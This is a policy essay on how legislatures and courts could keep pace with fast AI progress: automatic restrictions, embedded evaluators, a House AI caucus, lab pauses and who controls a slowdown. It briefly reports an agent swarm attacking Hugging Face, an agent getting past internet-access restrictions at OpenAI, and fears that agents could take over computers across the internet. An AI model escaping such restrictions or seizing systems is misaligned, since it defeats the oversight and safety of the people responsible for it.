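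A compulsory vote achieves little if the majority prefers to do nothing. Legislators could reverse the default, so that a restriction starts automatically when a developer crosses the threshold and lasts 90 days unless they vote to end it sooner or extend it. The automatic start would protect the public even if legislators could not agree, and the expiry date would keep the developer from being restricted indefinitely without review.

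Inspections also need people who already understand the subject, so that they don't have to be trained during a takeoff. Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995. California moved in the other direction in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, 2026).

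### AI tools for overseers

In *The AI Adoption Gap* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob of Forethought argues that the US government is adopting AI more slowly than private companies. If the gap keeps growing, officials may be unable to handle the problems AI causes, and democratic oversight will fall behind the groups it should cover. A government that puts off learning to use AI may also have to buy it in a rush during a crisis. But Vaintrob warns that careless adoption could let others exploit the government's systems.

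Chan and colleagues want governments to buy AI tools that strengthen the checks between branches, and to publish the documents that set out how government AI systems should behave. They also want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI that can detect, document and contest unlawful uses of AI. According to Ojha in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has similarly proposed giving citizens a right to use AI when they deal with actions of the state.

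AI tools could help a judge find the important page among a million, or help someone who has lost a benefit write an appeal. They could also make court queues longer. Federal courts already face a growing caseload, and if suing becomes cheaper, judges will need as much help as the people who sue.

Overseers will probably get AI tools later than the developers they oversee. Companies' internal models are already more capable than their public ones, and safety measures can widen that gap. Anthropic has paused general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. That may protect the public, but courts and committees that buy their AI on the market must use older models in the meantime. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, favours this approach. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports his view that research is unlikely to slow,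 but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

One of the AI Futures Project's proposals would bar companies from using a model for AI research until perhaps nine months after it finished training. This would give them a reason to sell a model before they could use it to build the next one, and overseers could buy it too. The rule would not stop an executive from using the new model for politics during those nine months, because it covers only AI research.

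The people closest to equal access are "embedded evaluators", outside experts who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to admit them, and Anthropic has begun. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that the companies are giving less than the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. These evaluators check companies, and no comparable outsider checks how the White House or the Pentagon uses AI.

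### The House AI caucus

On 19 November 2026, Representatives George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, announced an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which they chair. It is an informal group for House members interested in the subject. According to Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus will bring together developers, technical experts and officials to brief members after a serious incident and identify possible responses. It will also write and endorse bills. Lau and colleagues describe it as a rapid-response body that will draw on members' contacts in industry and the intelligence community.

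Besides its chairs, the new AI safety caucus has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. In *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, Smalley (2026) calls this notable given the White House's opposition to regulation. The founders include both sponsors of the FRONTIER Act.

A caucus can help members understand an incident sooner, but it cannot subpoena a company, hold a binding vote or bring a bill to the floor. In the invented example, if briefings cut the time to notice from 2 months to 1, the legislature would respond in 15 months instead of 16 and would still be a month late in a one-year takeoff. The caucus could do more if its members agreed on a bill before the next incident. Its members launched it 18 weeks after Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, and it has not yet had to respond to a new emergency.

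### The calls to slow down

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, points out that the signers wanted the means to slow down if necessary, not an immediate pause. One of their reasons was to gain time to strengthen oversight.

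Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow down now. His first reason was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. His second was that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take control of computers across the whole internet. He thought spending an extra year or two on making AI safe could greatly reduce the danger.

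Amodei proposed that companies admit embedded evaluators, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. An agreement between developers is legally difficult, probably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals, so he asked for government support. He did not want to wait for legislation, however, because "passing laws can take time" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

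President Trump refused two days later. He argued that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that new restrictions could help China, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*. That guardrail would not protect against a president who was himself concentrating power.

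By early December, Amodei's first step was the furthest along. Besides the two companies' promises, the voluntary accord that Trump signed with six companies supports outside checks. On the third step, the White House had agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, but a hotline cannot show whether the other side has slowed down. No law limited the pace of development, and AP reported on 4 December that Trump still wanted it to accelerate.

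### What the pauses bought

OpenAI was the first to pause training. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause. In August OpenAI said it had suspended part of its training for two weeks. In September it again stopped training its most capable models, after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself decides when they are sufficient.

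On 30 November, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why Anthropic had delayed training its next model, and set out a plan for legislation. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It was also trying out a 14-day wait before using any new frontier model to make future models more capable, with exemptions for safety and security research. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the delay helped Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others are following.

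These gains are real, but Anthropic reports them itself. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see when pretraining starts. It accepts that some delay happened, because Anthropic had told investors about it in October in a document where false statements carry legal risk. It adds that Anthropic's commercial releases continued, including two new models ten days before its shares began trading.

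The delay also did not return AI progress to its earlier pace. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At exactly double speed, a year shortened by six weeks would still contain almost 1.8 years of progress at the unassisted rate. Meanwhile, Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

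Public institutions made little use of the time. On 15 September ten House members from both parties asked their leaders for quick legislation, warning that Congress might not get another "warning shot". According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, the House then began its recess a day early, and the recess ran through the midterm elections. Work on legislation continued, however. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build new models. California enacted its auditing law without any pause in AI development. Phil Aroneanu, who runs a campaign to halt all frontier development, told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. The autumn's events are only weak evidence against his claim, because no pause was long or general enough to change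 the deadline Congress faced.

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) says he thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach the level he fears. The table adds six waits to the invented response windows for two takeoffs and compares the totals with a 16-month response time.

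| Wait per generation | Total added | Window, 4-month takeoff | Window, 1-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6 months, too late | 14 months, too late |
| 14 days | About 3 months | 9 months, too late | 17 months, in time |
| 60 days | About 12 months | 18 months, in time | 26 months, in time |
| 90 days | About 18 months | 24 months, in time | 32 months, in time |

The windows are upper limits, because older models would keep doing research during each wait. The four-month column is the least reliable, because a developer might claim that an improved version of a finished model isn't a new generation.

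### Who would control the brakes

Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism for slowing AI could let a government slow every company except one it favours. If AI progressed ten times as fast as it does today, a company exempted from a single 90-day wait could gain the equivalent of 30 months of progress at the present rate. Trump's administration has already withdrawn one developer's models from the public and barred that developer from military contracts, so selective use of such a power is easy to imagine.

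In Freedom Bunker's article, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch. He expects that if only rich companies can afford to follow the rules, those companies will be able to write them and keep newcomers out. Amodei's company would be among those that benefit. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* similarly called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve an American monopoly, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

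A government could also centralise development without favouring one company. If a law slowed private developers but exempted military or intelligence work, the state's own project would pull ahead.

The most concrete reply is to use rules that leave officials little discretion. The AI Futures Project suggests requiring every frontier company to devote at least 70% of its computing power to serving outside customers and 25% to safety research that it publishes. Auditors would only have to check how a company used its chips. The group also describes a more precise system in which outside assessors estimate the risk each company creates and the government sets a limit. It considers this system the best option if governments run it well, but says it is more open to abuse, because risk estimates are subjective and a hostile government could use them against one company.

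Even a uniform rule affects companies differently. A developer with four times as many chips as its rival would still have four times as many left for research. A newcomer with few customers might have to leave most of its chips idle to meet the 70% rule, while an established company would earn money from the same share of its chips. A general slowdown therefore tends to preserve companies' relative positions, whereas a leader that pauses alone lets its rivals catch up. Amodei says American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, which limits how long any of them will be willing to pause alone.

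Amodei's plan contains some protection against abuse. Regulators could block a model only under clear procedures, embedded evaluators could see whether a company was obeying, and states could pass stricter laws than the federal one. The weak point is the agency's power to extend the waiting period. A 90-day wait for everyone is hard to use against one company, but an agency could extend the wait for a company that has criticized the president and let a friendly one go ahead. Congress could require that any extension apply to every developer with a comparable model, including the government's own projects, and that the extension expire unless Congress renews it.
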